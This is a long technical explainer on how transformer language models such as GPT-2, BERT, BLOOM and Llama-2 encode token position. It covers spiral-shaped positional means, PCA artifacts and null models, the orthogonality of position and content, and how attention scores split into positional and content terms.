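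Wang and Chen found that BERT's stored position vectors need a very large number of dimensions to reach a high share of the total, whereas Song and Zhong's rank estimates are all close to a dozen. The different measures probably explain much of this apparent conflict. A cumulative share counts every small direction, and BERT's stored vectors may have a long tail of these, while ScreeNOT, which Song and Zhong used, discards any direction it can't distinguish from noise. Song and Zhong also measured hidden states that had passed through attention and feed-forward blocks, rather than the stored vectors.

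### Unfamiliar text and random tokens

A smooth curve could come from a gradual change in content through the texts. Song and Zhong therefore repeated the measurement on input unlike the training data, such as modern prose for the Shakespeare model, and on strings of random tokens. The ten lowest frequencies still accounted for 99.5% of the squared entries in GPT-2, 95.6% in BLOOM and 70.2% in BERT.

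The cleanest version of this test uses random tokens. They are drawn independently from one distribution, so the average token vector is the same at every position, apart from sampling error. Any clear curve in the positional means must therefore come from how the model processes a sequence.

The result is more informative for BLOOM, at 95.6%, than for GPT-2. GPT-2's stored position vectors are the same for every text, so a smooth curve at the input stays the same when the text changes, and for GPT-2 the test only shows that later layers don't destroy the curve when the content is strange. BLOOM's layers have to construct the curve from the causal mask and the distance penalties.

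BERT's 70.2% is far above the 1% expected of random vectors, but it is a different kind of result from the other two. Independent noise has little weight in this measure, so it would have to make up most of each vector's squared length to lower the share that much. The missing 30% more likely reflects real structure that changes too fast for the ten slowest waves to follow, possibly including the break at position 128.

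A high low-frequency share on both code and prose does not prove that GPT-2 has the same positional means for both, because two different smooth curves can each score 99%. Testing that would require comparing the means from the two kinds of text at each position. The tests do show that smoothness does not require familiar or even meaningful text, so in GPT-2 and BLOOM at least, it comes more from the model than from the documents.

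### Other sightings of the curve

Researchers had seen similar shapes before anyone used the mean decomposition to study them. *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space* (Cai et al., 2021) described isolated clusters and low-dimensional manifolds (curves or curved surfaces) in the hidden states of language models. It associated GPT-2 with a "Swiss roll", a sheet rolled into a spiral.

The positional mean offers a simple explanation for the roll. Suppose a hidden state is the sum of a point on a spiral, fixed by the token's position, and a content part that varies mostly at right angles to the plane of the spiral. All the tokens at one position then form a streak that sticks out of the plane, and the streaks of successive positions line up along the spiral to form a rolled-up sheet. This is a conjecture about that plot, but it is easy to test by subtracting the positional means from the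 hidden states and plotting them again. If the explanation is right, the roll should disappear.

The low dimension of a whole cloud of hidden states is a separate matter. *IsoScore* (2021) introduced a score for how evenly a set of vectors uses its available dimensions, and repeated the measurements of Cai and colleagues on WikiText-2 for GPT-2, its predecessor GPT, BERT and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The hidden states used even fewer dimensions than earlier work had suggested. By this score, GPT and GPT-2 did not use a single dimension evenly. This is little evidence about the positional curve, because a few huge coordinates, such as those of GPT-2's first token, are enough to produce such a result.

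In 2022 and 2023, independent researchers plotted GPT-2's stored position vectors in three dimensions and found a helix. It appears in most sizes of GPT-2, though less clearly in the largest. It also appears in copies that a group at Stanford trained from scratch, where it has more turns and a rougher line. Much of the irregularity in OpenAI's versions comes from the first hundred positions. Without them, the helix is cleaner and three dimensions explain more of the variance.

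Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025), in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, found that the helix is still visible inside the network. They ran 128 book passages of 1,024 tokens through GPT-2, scaled the hidden states to length one, and averaged them over passages and the middle layers. (They call the model GPT-2 Large but number its blocks from 0 to 11, which fits GPT-2 small.) They reduced the averages to six principal components and plotted all 15 pairs. Every plot showed a clear pattern along the sequence, which they take as a sign that the shape is high-dimensional.

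That description is compatible with a stable rank near 2. PCA plots are usually scaled to fill the frame, so a component with 1% of the variance can look as orderly as one with 50%. A curve with a dozen detectable directions should show a pattern in at least the first six components. The exact number of positional components in these plots is uncertain because Ning and colleagues did not subtract the overall mean before the PCA, and one of the six may mostly reflect that mean. Averaging over layers also mixes curves that may differ from layer to layer.

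A spiral can also appear for a kind of position that no model receives as an input, as with the character-count curve that Gurnee and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) looked for a similar curve in Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, by averaging its internal activations for each character position in the line. In early layers the averages formed a line, with late positions so close together that they were hard to tell apart. At layers 18 and 22 they formed a smooth spiral, and by layer 26 the curve had extra bends. Claude's curve was already present after layer 2. Gemma has no table of vectors for character counts, so it must compute this spiral from the text. A spiral in the hidden states therefore doesn't prove that a model started with one at its input.

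## Why a smooth curve looks like a spiral, and when it is not smooth

A PCA plot of the positional means is determined by their table of inner products. Let G be this table for T vectors that sum to zero. An eigenvector of G is a list of T numbers, one per position, that is only rescaled when multiplied by G, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. If u_k is the k-th eigenvector, with length one, and λ_k is its eigenvalue, then the coordinate of position t on the k-th principal component is √λ_k · u_k(t). A two-dimensional plot therefore shows one eigenvector of G against another, and a spiral appears when both look like slow waves.

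### Why smooth tables consist of slow waves

Song and Zhong prove a theorem that links smoothness to slow waves. They assume that the positional means have length one and sum to zero. This is an idealisation, because scaling the means to equal length usually spoils the zero sum. They extend G to a table G̃, twice as long and twice as wide, by adding its mirror images, so that the pattern has no jump where it repeats. Their measure of roughness compares neighbouring entries:

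Δ^(1,1)G̃_t,t' = T² (G̃_t,t' − G̃_t−1,t' − G̃_t,t'−1 + G̃_t−1,t'−1)

If G is a smooth function of t/T and t'/T, the factor T² keeps this value roughly the same for short and long texts. Repeating the operation m times gives Δ^(m,m). By the theorem, there is a k × k matrix B such that

(1/T) ‖G − F_k B (F_k B)ᵀ‖ ≤ 6/(8k)^m · max |Δ^(m,m)G̃|

The columns of F_k are k slow cosine waves, and ‖·‖ is the largest singular value. If the m-th differences stay below a fixed limit, k slow waves reproduce the table with an error of at most 6/(8k)^m times that limit. With ten waves, the factor is 0.075 for m = 1 and 0.0009 for m = 2.

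The proof relies on a basic fact of Fourier analysis. Taking differences multiplies a slow wave by a small number and a fast wave by a large one, roughly in proportion to frequency. Conversely, the coefficient of the s-th wave in G̃ equals its coefficient in the table of m-th differences, divided by something that grows like s^m. If the differences are bounded, the fast waves can have only small coefficients, and dropping them costs little. (One lemma in the proof contains a constant that is off by a factor of two, but a later step is generous enough for the bound to hold when k is well below T.)

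The bound is much too loose to explain why ten waves account for more than 99% of GPT-2's table. The vector in the middle of the text has a similarity of 1 with itself. Since the vectors sum to zero, it also has a negative similarity with the vector at some other position, at most half a text away. For similarity to fall from 1 to below 0 within half a text, some first difference must be at least 8. With ten waves and m = 1, the bound therefore cannot guarantee an error below 0.6. Using no waves would give an error of about 0.5 in GPT-2, where half of the squared length lies along one direction.

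The factor for m = 2 is far smaller, but unless the curve flattens out at both ends of the text, the mirror images give G̃ a crease along its edges, and second differences at a crease grow with T. The theorem describes a real mechanism, but it does not imply the 99%, which is a measured result.

### From slow waves to circles and horseshoes

The simplest case is a table in which similarity depends only on distance. Suppose the positions form a ring, with the last next to the first, and G_t,t' = g(t − t') with g(d) = g(−d). Multiplying G by the wave cos(ωt), where ω = 2πk/T, gives

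Σ_d g(d) cos(ω(t − d)) = cos(ωt) Σ_d g(d) cos(ωd) + sin(ωt) Σ_d g(d) sin(ωd)

The last sum is zero, because g takes the same value at d and −d while the sine changes sign. The result is the original wave times λ(ω) = Σ_d g(d) cos(ωd). The same calculation works for sin(ωt), with the same λ(ω). The eigenvectors are therefore pure waves whatever g is, and g only determines their eigenvalues. If similarity falls off gradually with distance, the slowest waves have the largest eigenvalues. The first two components are then a cosine and a sine of equal size, and plotting one against the other gives a circle.

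This algebra appears in several fields. In *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, Park (2024) relates the principal components of physical systems on a regular grid to Fourier waves. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument from shifts along a ring to other symmetries, and derives a spherical geometry for how language models represent the positions of stars and other celestial objects.

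A text has two ends, which changes the waves slightly. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, solve the case of evenly spaced points whose similarity falls exponentially with distance. With x = t/T running from 0 to 1 and a similarity of e^(−|x − x'|), the first two eigenvectors are approximately

u_1 ∝ sin(3.67(x − ½))

u_2 ∝ cos(6.39(x − ½)) + constant

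The sine covers 58% of a cycle, so it rises over nearly the whole text. The cosine covers one cycle, so it is high in the middle and low at both ends. Plotted against each other, they form a horseshoe. Its ends curl inwards slightly, although the first and last positions are further apart in the full space than any other pair.

A horseshoe appears whenever the first eigenvector only rises and the second rises and then falls, even if they are not exact sines and cosines. Diaconis and colleagues point out that standard theory guarantees such a pair for tables of this kind. If the vectors also gradually become longer or shorter as the curve turns in a plane, its distance from the centre changes and it becomes a spiral.

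### The same shapes from votes and random walks

If almost any gradually changing series gives arches, circles or spirals, a plot of GPT-2's positional means reveals little about GPT-2. Statisticians knew about this problem long before transformers. Ecologists get horseshoe-shaped plots when they compare the species found at different altitudes, and psychologists call the pattern the Guttman effect.

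Diaconis and colleagues measured how often each pair of 401 members of the US House of Representatives disagreed in 669 votes in 2005. Multidimensional scaling, a relative of PCA that starts from distances, gave two horseshoes, one for each party. Their explanation assumes only that every member has a place on a line from left to right and that each bill splits the line at a random point. Two members then disagree with a probability equal to the distance between them. The method produces the curvature, and only the order of members along the curve reflects their politics.

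A random walk has even less structure. At each step it adds an independent random vector to the current position. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, consider a space with many more dimensions than steps. The steps are then nearly at right angles to each other, so the inner product of two points on the walk depends only on how many steps they share. For a long walk, the k-th principal component is proportional to cos(πkt/T), and its share of the variance is

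6/(π²k²)

The first component explains 61% of the variance, the second 15%, and the first twelve together 95%. The first two components trace a parabola, since cos(2θ) = 2cos²(θ) − 1. Other pairs trace Lissajous curves, the looping figures made by two coordinates oscillating at different frequencies. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions closely matched the predicted curves.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein did this calculation because researchers were using PCA to plot the path of a network's weights during training, and had noted that most of the variance was in the first two components. A random walk has the same property. The variances for ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, resembled those of a random walk with a steady drift.

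Neuroscientists have the same difficulty with recordings of brain activity. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, discuss a paper by Shinn on "phantom oscillations", waves that PCA produces from data that do not oscillate. Smoothness is one cause, and small shifts in time are another. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* works through an example of the latter. Suppose every neuron responds with the same bell-shaped signal z(t), scaled by a factor a_i, so that the whole population moves along one direction. If neuron i has a small time shift τ_i, its response is approximately

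y_i(t) ≈ a_i z(t) + a_i τ_i z'(t)

PCA now finds a second component shaped like the derivative of z, and larger shifts add higher derivatives, so one signal produces several wave-like components. The same could happen in a transformer if many coordinates of the positional means were slightly shifted copies of the same profile. A dozen detectable dimensions could therefore come from fewer than a dozen separate signals.

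### What the measurements add to the plot

Song and Zhong measure low rank and smoothness from the vectors themselves, so the two findings do not depend on how a plot looks. Neither finding is specific to transformers, though. A random walk has a stable rank of 1.6, and the exponential table above has one of 1.9, against about 2 for GPT-2. The ten slowest waves account for more than 99% of the squared entries in a random walk's table, as they do in GPT-2's. The theorem does not cover the random walk, because the walk's table has a crease along its diagonal where the differences grow with T. A series can therefore pass the tests for low rank and low frequency without being smooth in the theorem's sense.

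The measurements show that the vectors for different positions are related. This is a substantive finding for GPT-2, because its position vectors start training as independent random vectors and nothing in the architecture forces neighbours to become similar. The spiral shape adds little to this finding.

The sizes of individual waves are more informative than the total for the first ten. In Song and Zhong's breakdown for GPT-2, the lowest frequency accounts for 39.4% of the squared coefficients and the lowest three for 95.4%. In a random walk, the half-oscillation accounts for roughly 80% or more and the constant wave for almost nothing. GPT-2's 39.4% matches neither value, so its curve is not a plain random walk, although the usual summaries look much the same for both.

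A proper comparison needs a null model, which generates artificial data that is smooth but has no other structure. Shuffling the positions is too weak a null because it destroys all smoothness, so any smooth series would pass the test. A better null keeps the average similarity at each distance. To build it, the researcher averages the inner products of all positional means d places apart, for every d, and then draws random vectors of the same dimension whose expected inner products match these averages. Applying the same PCA and summaries to many such draws shows what smoothness alone produces. An arch, a low stable rank or a high share of slow waves would then be evidence of further structure only if it fell outside the range of the draws. The wider spacing of GPT-2's earliest positions and the break at position 128 in BERT should stand out from the draws, since both depend on where in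 the text a position is.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein analyse a simple family of series that could serve as a rougher version of this null:

x_t = (1 − α) x_t−1 + random step

With α = 0 this is a random walk, and with α = 1 the vectors are independent. α is the only parameter to fit to the measured similarities. Testing claims about what training contributes requires a different null, an untrained copy of the model. This matters most for BLOOM, because the causal mask and distance penalties might produce part of its curve even without training.

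A generic shape can still reflect structure in the data. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) study words for times and places. They find that how often two months appear together in text depends mainly on the time between them, and prove that, given this pattern, simple word-embedding models must arrange the months in a circle. Years form an open curve because they do not repeat. Whether the curve closes therefore depends on the data and is not imposed by PCA.

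Karkada and colleagues also predict the size of every wave from a single free parameter, assuming that similarity declines exponentially. Their predictions agree well with measurements in word embeddings and language models. When they erased the statistics on how often months occur together, the circle survived in 1,000-dimensional embeddings, because many other words, such as "ski" and "beach", are also seasonal. These results concern words, so they do not explain GPT-2's position vectors. But predicting the wave sizes and disturbing the supposed cause would be stronger tests of the positional curve than another plot.

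### A transformer with a broken curve

Trained transformers do not always develop a smooth curve. Song and Zhong trained a small model with four layers, four heads and 256 coordinates on addition problems written as "a+b=c", with one character per token and numbers of five to ten digits. The model got more than 99% of new problems of these lengths right, yet its table of positional similarities was full of abrupt jumps. The ten slowest waves accounted for only about 50% of the sum of the table's squared entries.

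The contrast with GPT-2's 99% is even larger than it looks. The longest addition problem has 33 characters, so ten waves are nearly a third of those available, and independent random vectors would score almost 30%, compared with 1% for a 512-token text. The small Shakespeare model is a fairer comparison, since it also reads single characters and has a context of 128 characters. It scored 84% even on Wikipedia text.

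The addition model failed on shorter numbers. A second version, with rotary embeddings instead of position vectors, also had a broken table and failed. The accuracies are for 1,000 problems at each length.

| Digits per number | Absolute position embeddings | Rotary embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.6% | 35.6% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 13.4% |
| 3 | 11.1% | 20.0% |
| 4 | 9.9% | 38.5% |

Song and Zhong believe the lack of smoothness is probably an intrinsic bottleneck for arithmetic. The experiment does not establish this, because both models have a broken table and both fail, so there is no smooth addition model for comparison. The broken table also does not prevent arithmetic altogether, since accuracy is over 99% on the training lengths.

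The training data could explain both the jumps and the failure. To add two numbers, a model has to match each digit of the first with the digit of the same place value in the second, which may be ten characters away. Adjacent digits have different place values, so there is less reason than in prose for neighbouring positions to have similar vectors. A model that learns such matches only for numbers of five to ten digits may well fail on other lengths, even if its positional means are smooth. For example, the plus sign was always the sixth to eleventh character in training, but in a two-digit problem it is the third, where the model had seen only digits.

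As in the digit-reversal task, the positional means also include content because the format is fixed. The first five characters are always digits and the sixth is sometimes a plus sign, so some of the jumps may come from content rather than position.

Two further experiments could test whether rough position vectors cause the failure or only occur alongside it. One is to train the model on the same problems with fixed, slowly varying position vectors. If roughness causes the failure, accuracy on short numbers should rise. The other is to add short numbers to the training data. If accuracy on other unseen lengths then improves while the position vectors stay rough, roughness did not cause the failure.

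## Whether position and content lie at right angles

A positional part is easiest to remove or read if it lies in directions that content does not use. Song and Zhong report that GPT-2 and BERT come close to this, with positional means almost at right angles to context means. They call this property incoherence, a term from signal processing. The name can mislead, because a low value on their scale means high incoherence.

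### An average or a maximum

The relevant measure is the absolute cosine similarity between each positional mean and each context mean, since signed cosines would largely cancel. With 512 positions and 6,400 sequences, each layer has about 3.3 million of these values. Song and Zhong define incoherence in their text as the largest of them, but the caption of their results table describes an average.

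Random vectors give very different results under the two definitions. The squared cosines between a vector and d perpendicular axes add up to one, so the squared cosine of two random vectors is 1/d on average. When d is large, the cosine follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1/√d, and its average absolute value is

√(2/(πd))

The most extreme of 3.3 million normal draws lies about 5.2 standard deviations from zero, so the expected maximum is roughly 5.2/√d. It would be somewhat lower if the positional means filled only a few dimensions, because the pairs would then be less independent. For GPT-2, it would be about 0.15 if the means lay in a plane.

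| Model | Coordinates | Reported incoherence | Random vectors, average | Random vectors, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, BERT | 768 | about 0.04 to 0.05 | 0.029 | 0.19 |
| BLOOM | 1,024 | about 0.15 | 0.025 | 0.16 |
| Llama-2 | 4,096 | 0.19 to 0.32 | 0.012 | 0.08 |

If the reported values are averages, position and context are slightly less orthogonal in GPT-2 and BERT than random vectors would be, with cosines 1.4 to 1.7 times the chance level. The cosine is six times the chance level in BLOOM and 15 to 26 times in Llama-2. Position and context would then clearly overlap in Llama-2, though a cosine of 0.32 still corresponds to an angle of 71 degrees.

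If the values are maxima, position and content look much closer to perpendicular in all the models. GPT-2 and BERT would be far below chance and BLOOM at about chance. In Llama-2, only the worst of several million pairs would reach 0.19 to 0.32, and nearly all the others could be almost perpendicular.

The published numbers are more likely averages than maxima. The caption describes them directly, and a maximum of 0.05 in GPT-2 would mean that no text on any topic aligns even slightly with any of the 512 positional means. Random vectors don't meet that condition, and nothing in training obviously enforces it.

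Song and Zhong give about 0.1 as the value for random vectors, which makes position and content in GPT-2 and BERT look closer to orthogonal than chance. But 0.1 is the expected average in about 64 dimensions, or the expected maximum of only about a hundred pairs in 768 dimensions, so it fits neither definition here. Against the right baseline for an average, GPT-2's result is no closer to orthogonal than chance.

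The values in the table are also averages over layers, and the spread between layers is large. If eleven layers had an incoherence of 0.03 and a twelfth had 0.25, the average would be 0.048, about what Song and Zhong report for GPT-2.

### What chance already provides

In a space with hundreds of dimensions, position and content can be nearly orthogonal by chance. If the positional part spans k of the d dimensions, a randomly oriented content vector has on average k/d of its squared length in that part of the space. For 12 dimensions out of 768, that is 1.6%, so removing them would leave on average 98.4% of the content's squared length, even if the model had never learned to separate position from content.

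Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues raise a similar objection to a prize-winning paper on how language models represent concepts. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, they report that random inputs give similar results, which undermines the earlier paper's conclusions.

In GPT-2, the low dimension of the positional part is a more substantial finding than its angle to the content part. The position vectors and token vectors are independent and random before training, so the cosines between them are already at chance level. Almost every pair is nearly perpendicular, but GPT-2 has 1,024 position vectors, and 1,024 random vectors span all 768 dimensions of the hidden state. Deleting that span would delete the whole hidden state, so low cosines don't guarantee that position can be removed without also removing content. Training makes removal possible by concentrating the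 positional part in a few directions, and near-orthogonality then follows with little else required.

Training could still have destroyed it. Position and content might both have drifted into the same few directions, since the hidden states of trained models are far from evenly spread. This suggests a second baseline, in which the positional means are random draws from the same elongated cloud as the context means. If the cloud's singular values are σ₁, σ₂ and so on, the average squared cosine of two draws is approximately

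(σ₁⁴ + σ₂⁴ + …) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)²

The reciprocal of this fraction is the participation ratio, another estimate of effective rank. With a participation ratio of 64, the average absolute cosine would be 0.1, as Song and Zhong suggest, and GPT-2's 0.04 to 0.05 would then be evidence that position lies away from the main directions of content. This baseline could be measured from the cosines between the context means of unrelated texts. It would test whether the positional means overlap with content less than other content does, while the random-direction baseline tests whether they overlap with it less than a random direction does.

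Chance also produces more variation than the number of pairs suggests. In the extreme case where all positional means lie along one line and all context means along another, the 3.3 million absolute cosines are equal. If the two lines have random directions in 768 dimensions, that shared value exceeds 0.045 about one time in five. GPT-2's small excess over 0.029 is therefore not much evidence of overlap either.

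A fairer test would apply one random rotation to all the positional means and leave the context means fixed. This preserves the shape of both sets and changes only their relative orientation. Repeating this with a thousand random rotations would show the range of incoherence values that chance produces for sets of these shapes.

### One shared direction

A single shared direction could produce the high values for BLOOM and Llama-2, even if position and context overlap nowhere else. Suppose one direction holds a quarter of the squared length of every positional mean and every context mean. Each normalized mean then has a component of magnitude 0.5 in that direction, so the average incoherence is about 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 even if everything else is perpendicular. In Llama-2, massive activations are an obvious candidate for the source of such a direction.

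A direction shared by position and context can also go unnoticed. If it holds 4% of the squared length in each set and the rest is random, the average absolute cosine in 768 dimensions is about 0.044, which is within GPT-2's range.

Principal angles can show whether the position and context subspaces share a single direction or overlap more broadly. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. The second is the smallest angle between vectors that are each at right angles to the first vector chosen from their own subspace, and so on. One angle near zero followed by angles near 90 degrees would mean a single shared direction, which a researcher could examine or remove. Many moderate angles would mean that position and context are more thoroughly mixed. The subspaces must contain only directions that stand out from the sampling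 noise, because otherwise both fill the whole space and every angle is zero.

### Token identity is missing from the comparison

Even if the positional and context means were perfectly orthogonal, that would not show that position is orthogonal to most of what people call content, because the identity of each token is in the residual.

In the following example, the hidden states have two coordinates. The second is 2 throughout text A and −2 throughout text B. The first coordinate varies with the position and with the token:

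| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A, first coordinate | −1 | −3 | 3 | 1 |
| Text B, first coordinate | −5 | 1 | −1 | 5 |
| Average | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 |

The positional means lie entirely along the first coordinate, and the context means, (0,2) and (0,−2), lie entirely along the second, so both the average and the maximum incoherence are zero. But the first coordinate also holds all the residuals, which are 2 or −2. Deleting this coordinate would remove both the position and every difference between tokens in the same text. Reading the position from it would also fail, because in text A the value is higher at position 1 than at position 2.

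Something similar could easily happen in a language model. Suppose commas make up 5% of the tokens in every text. The direction that distinguishes commas from words would then barely appear in the context means, because the average along it would be the same in every text. That direction could coincide with a positional direction without raising incoherence. Even tokens whose frequency varies between texts affect the context means only weakly. If token vectors were independent, averaging 512 of them would shrink their typical length by a factor of about 23.

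A better measure would use the whole non-positional part, cvec. If P is the projection onto the positional directions, the share of content that they contain is

Σ_c Σ_t |P cvec_c,t|² / Σ_c Σ_t |cvec_c,t|²

If P is randomly oriented, the expected share is again k/d. Unlike incoherence, this ratio reflects every difference between tokens, including commas and names, and it equals the share of squared length that a projection would remove.

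### A partition made without position labels

*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) provides evidence about token identity without using the mean decomposition. Huang and Hahn divided the hidden states of GPT-2 small into perpendicular blocks, using a method that was not given information about which tokens stood at which positions or what any block should contain.

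Neighbor distance minimization rotates the 768-dimensional space and divides the rotated coordinates into blocks. For each hidden state and each block, it finds the most similar vector among about 400,000 others, comparing only the coordinates in that block. It then adjusts the rotation to minimize the distances to these nearest neighbors.

The method should tend to put position and topic in different blocks, because unrelated variables are easier to match separately. Suppose a block encoded only position, with 500 possible values. A hidden state would then have a close neighbour if another hidden state came from roughly the same position. If the block also encoded one of 100 topics, the two would have to match on both, out of 50,000 combinations, so close neighbours would be rarer.

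The blocks start with 32 dimensions each. During training, the method estimates the mutual information between blocks, meaning how much one reveals about another, and merges pairs that remain strongly related. After the fifth layer, merging left eleven blocks of 32 to 128 dimensions. One of the 32-dimensional blocks tracks position and another tracks the topic. A 96-dimensional block holds mostly the current token, and a 64-dimensional block holds mostly the previous one.

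To find out what a block contains, Huang and Hahn took one token's hidden state and searched about 1.2 million others for those pointing in nearly the same direction within that block, usually with a cosine similarity above 0.85. In the position block, the word "a" at about position 118 matched tokens at similar positions in other texts. The words on either side matched tokens around positions 117 and 119, and two tokens much further into their texts matched tokens around positions 565 and 384. In the token block, the same "a" matched other instances of "a", and in the topic block it matched tokens in passages about licences and permission.

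The blocks are perpendicular by construction, because the rotation forces them to be. The finding is that a perpendicular division exists in which position, topic and the current token mostly fall into separate blocks, which the method does not guarantee. If GPT-2 had stored position and token identity in the same directions, as in the example with two coordinates, no rotation could have put them in different blocks.

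It is unclear how cleanly position and content separate, because the evidence about position consists of examples. Cosine similarity mostly reflects the largest components, so a block could also hold weaker information that the matches don't reveal. The positional curve has only about a dozen detectable dimensions and every block has at least 32, so there is room for other information. Other blocks may also hold some positional information. In another 32-dimensional block, nearly all hidden states point the same way, and their length is usually between 10 and 50 but about 2,000 for the token that marks the end of a text. GPT-2 has massive activations only at the first token, so this block may hold these activations if the end marker also opened the texts.

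Huang and Hahn also ran five numerical tests, in which they replaced one block at a time with its value from a different input and measured the effect on GPT-2's predictions. They used the Gini coefficient to measure how concentrated the effects were. It is 0 if all blocks matter equally and close to 1 if only one matters. The coefficient averaged 0.71 for their blocks, compared with 0.21 for random blocks and 0.56 for blocks built by clustering features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states into many simpler components. In the test on the previous token, replacing one block had an effect of 3.60, and replacing any other had an effect of at most 0.03.

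None of these tests changes a token's absolute position. Two of them concern "subject position", which here means whether the subject's name comes first or second in a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store". The score of 0.71 is the highest among 24 settings, the lowest of which scored 0.52, and the researchers chose that setting by its performance on these same tests. The number of blocks after the fifth layer varied from five to fourteen between settings, so the division into eleven blocks depends partly on the settings. When the hidden states came from OpenWebText, the best score was 0.61.

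To connect this study to the mean decomposition, one could measure how much of the squared length of GPT-2's positional means lies in the position block. A random 32-dimensional block should contain about 4% of it. If the position block contains nearly all of it, two very different methods have found the same part of the hidden state.

### Why a model might keep them apart

Huang and Hahn also suggest why a model might learn this arrangement. They trained a small network to compress 40 features into 12 dimensions and reconstruct them. The features came in two groups of 20, and at most one feature per group could be active at a time. The network packed each group into about five dimensions and made the two groups perpendicular. Features that occur together interfere with each other unless they are at right angles, while those that never occur together can share dimensions without much confusion.

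Position and content fit this pattern well. A token has only one position, so positions can share a small space. But every token has both a position and an identity, so overlap between the two would always cause interference. In the small network, the right angles became less exact when each group was inactive 75% of the time, so both were active together in only about 6% of cases. Position is never absent, so by this reasoning it should be among the best-separated variables in a language model.

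The argument predicts that position takes up few dimensions and lies at right angles to content. It doesn't predict a smooth curve, because the features in the small network had no order. It also depends on the network having enough dimensions. When the researchers gave a network four groups and only 10 dimensions, two of the groups shared space. A language model like GPT-2 has far more to represent than 768 dimensions can hold without overlap, so it may keep position separate from the most common content but with some interference from the rest.

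### What right angles are good for

Subtracting pos_t removes the positional mean whatever the angle between position and content, so a researcher who knows a token's position does not need orthogonality. Orthogonality becomes useful when the position is unknown, or when a fixed matrix has to handle every position. This is the situation inside the model, where a weight matrix receives the hidden state without the token's position as a separate input.

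Suppose the centred hidden state is a·p + b·c, where p and c are directions of length one for position and content, a and b are their amounts, and ρ is the cosine similarity of p and c. The inner product with p is then

a + ρb

so the content adds an error of ρb. Removing the direction p from the hidden state eliminates the position, and reduces the length of the content from b to b√(1 − ρ²). At ρ = 0.05, the content loses only about 0.1% of its length, but the error in reading the position is 5% of b. If the content is ten times as large as the positional part, that error is half the size of the signal. At ρ = 0.32, the content loses about 5% of its length and the error is 32% of b. An overlap small enough for removal can therefore still be too large for reading.

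A model can also read the position using a direction perpendicular to the content instead of p itself. With p = (1, 0) and c = (0.32, 0.95), the vector r = (1, −0.34) has an inner product of 1 with p and approximately 0 with c, so it recovers a without interference even though p and c are not orthogonal. However, r is about 6% longer than p, so it amplifies other noise by that much. As the angle between p and c shrinks, r gets longer and the noise grows.

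This works perfectly only if there is some direction along which the content does not vary. If the content varies in all dimensions, a model can at best read position along a direction where the content varies little compared with the position. The overlap in Llama-2 would therefore make position harder, but not impossible, to read.

Some models avoid the problem by keeping position and content in separate streams. For a model with a single stream, Song and Zhong use near-orthogonality in a theorem about when attention weights factorise into a position part and a content part.

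## How attention heads read position and content separately

When a head decides how much a token at position t should attend to an earlier token at position s, everything it can use from the two hidden states goes into one number, the score:

h_tᵀ W h_s, with W = W_q W_kᵀ / √dₖ

W_q and W_k are the head's query and key matrices, and W combines them into a d × d matrix. The formula omits the normalisation step before attention. The score is linear in each hidden state, so if each hidden state is split into a sum of parts, the score also splits into a sum of terms.

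### Four terms in every score

Song and Zhong set the global mean aside and write each hidden state as pos + cvec, where cvec is the non-positional part. The score becomes

pos_tᵀ W pos_s + pos_tᵀ W cvec_s + cvec_tᵀ W pos_s + cvec_tᵀ W cvec_s

The position–position term is the same for every text, so it can make a head attend to the previous token whatever the words are. The content–content term depends on how the content of the two tokens matches. Each cross term pairs the position of one token with the content of the other. The position–content term might make tokens late in a text attend more to names, and the content–position term might make a question mark attend more to the start of the text.

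A small example has two texts, "red blue red" and "blue red blue", and hidden states with two coordinates. The first coordinate is −1, 0 or 1, depending on the position. The second is 1 for "red" and −1 for "blue". The global mean is zero, the positional means lie along the first coordinate, and the non-positional parts lie along the second. Let W have the rows (2, 1) and (−1, 2). The third token of each text then has these scores:

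| | "red" (1) | "blue" (2) | "red" (3) | "blue" (1) | "red" (2) | "blue" (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position–position | −2 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Position–content | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Content–position | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Content–content | 2 | −2 | 2 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| Score | 2 | −3 | 4 | −2 | −1 | 4 |
| Attention weight | 12% | 0.1% | 88% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 99% |

Both texts have the same pattern of matches, and without the cross terms their attention weights would be identical, with 98% on the third token and 1.8% on the first. The cross terms change sign with the colour of the words, raising the first token's weight to 12% in the first text and lowering it to 0.2% in the second. Position and content are orthogonal here, but the cross terms are not zero because the off-diagonal entries of W connect the two coordinates. Orthogonal vectors therefore keep position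 and content separate inside a head only if the weight matrix also keeps them separate.

Including the global mean μ adds five terms. Three of them, μᵀWμ, pos_tᵀWμ and cvec_tᵀWμ, don't depend on the key token, so they shift all of a query's scores equally and the softmax cancels them. The other two, μᵀW pos_s and μᵀW cvec_s, favour certain positions and certain content respectively, regardless of the query. Song and Zhong compared plots for a GPT-2 head with and without μ and concluded that it hardly affects the interpretation, but they included it when measuring local attention, where it made a difference.

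### Telling heads apart

Plotting the four terms separately can show why a head attends where it does. Song and Zhong did this for selected heads in GPT-2 and BLOOM, focusing on patterns involved in induction, which is the completion of a repeated sequence. For example, if "Ada Lovelace" occurred earlier and the text has just reached "Ada" again, the model predicts "Lovelace". The position–position term accounts for most of the pattern in heads that attend to neighbouring tokens, while the content–content term accounts for most of it in heads that attend to earlier copies of the current token or to the token after such a copy.

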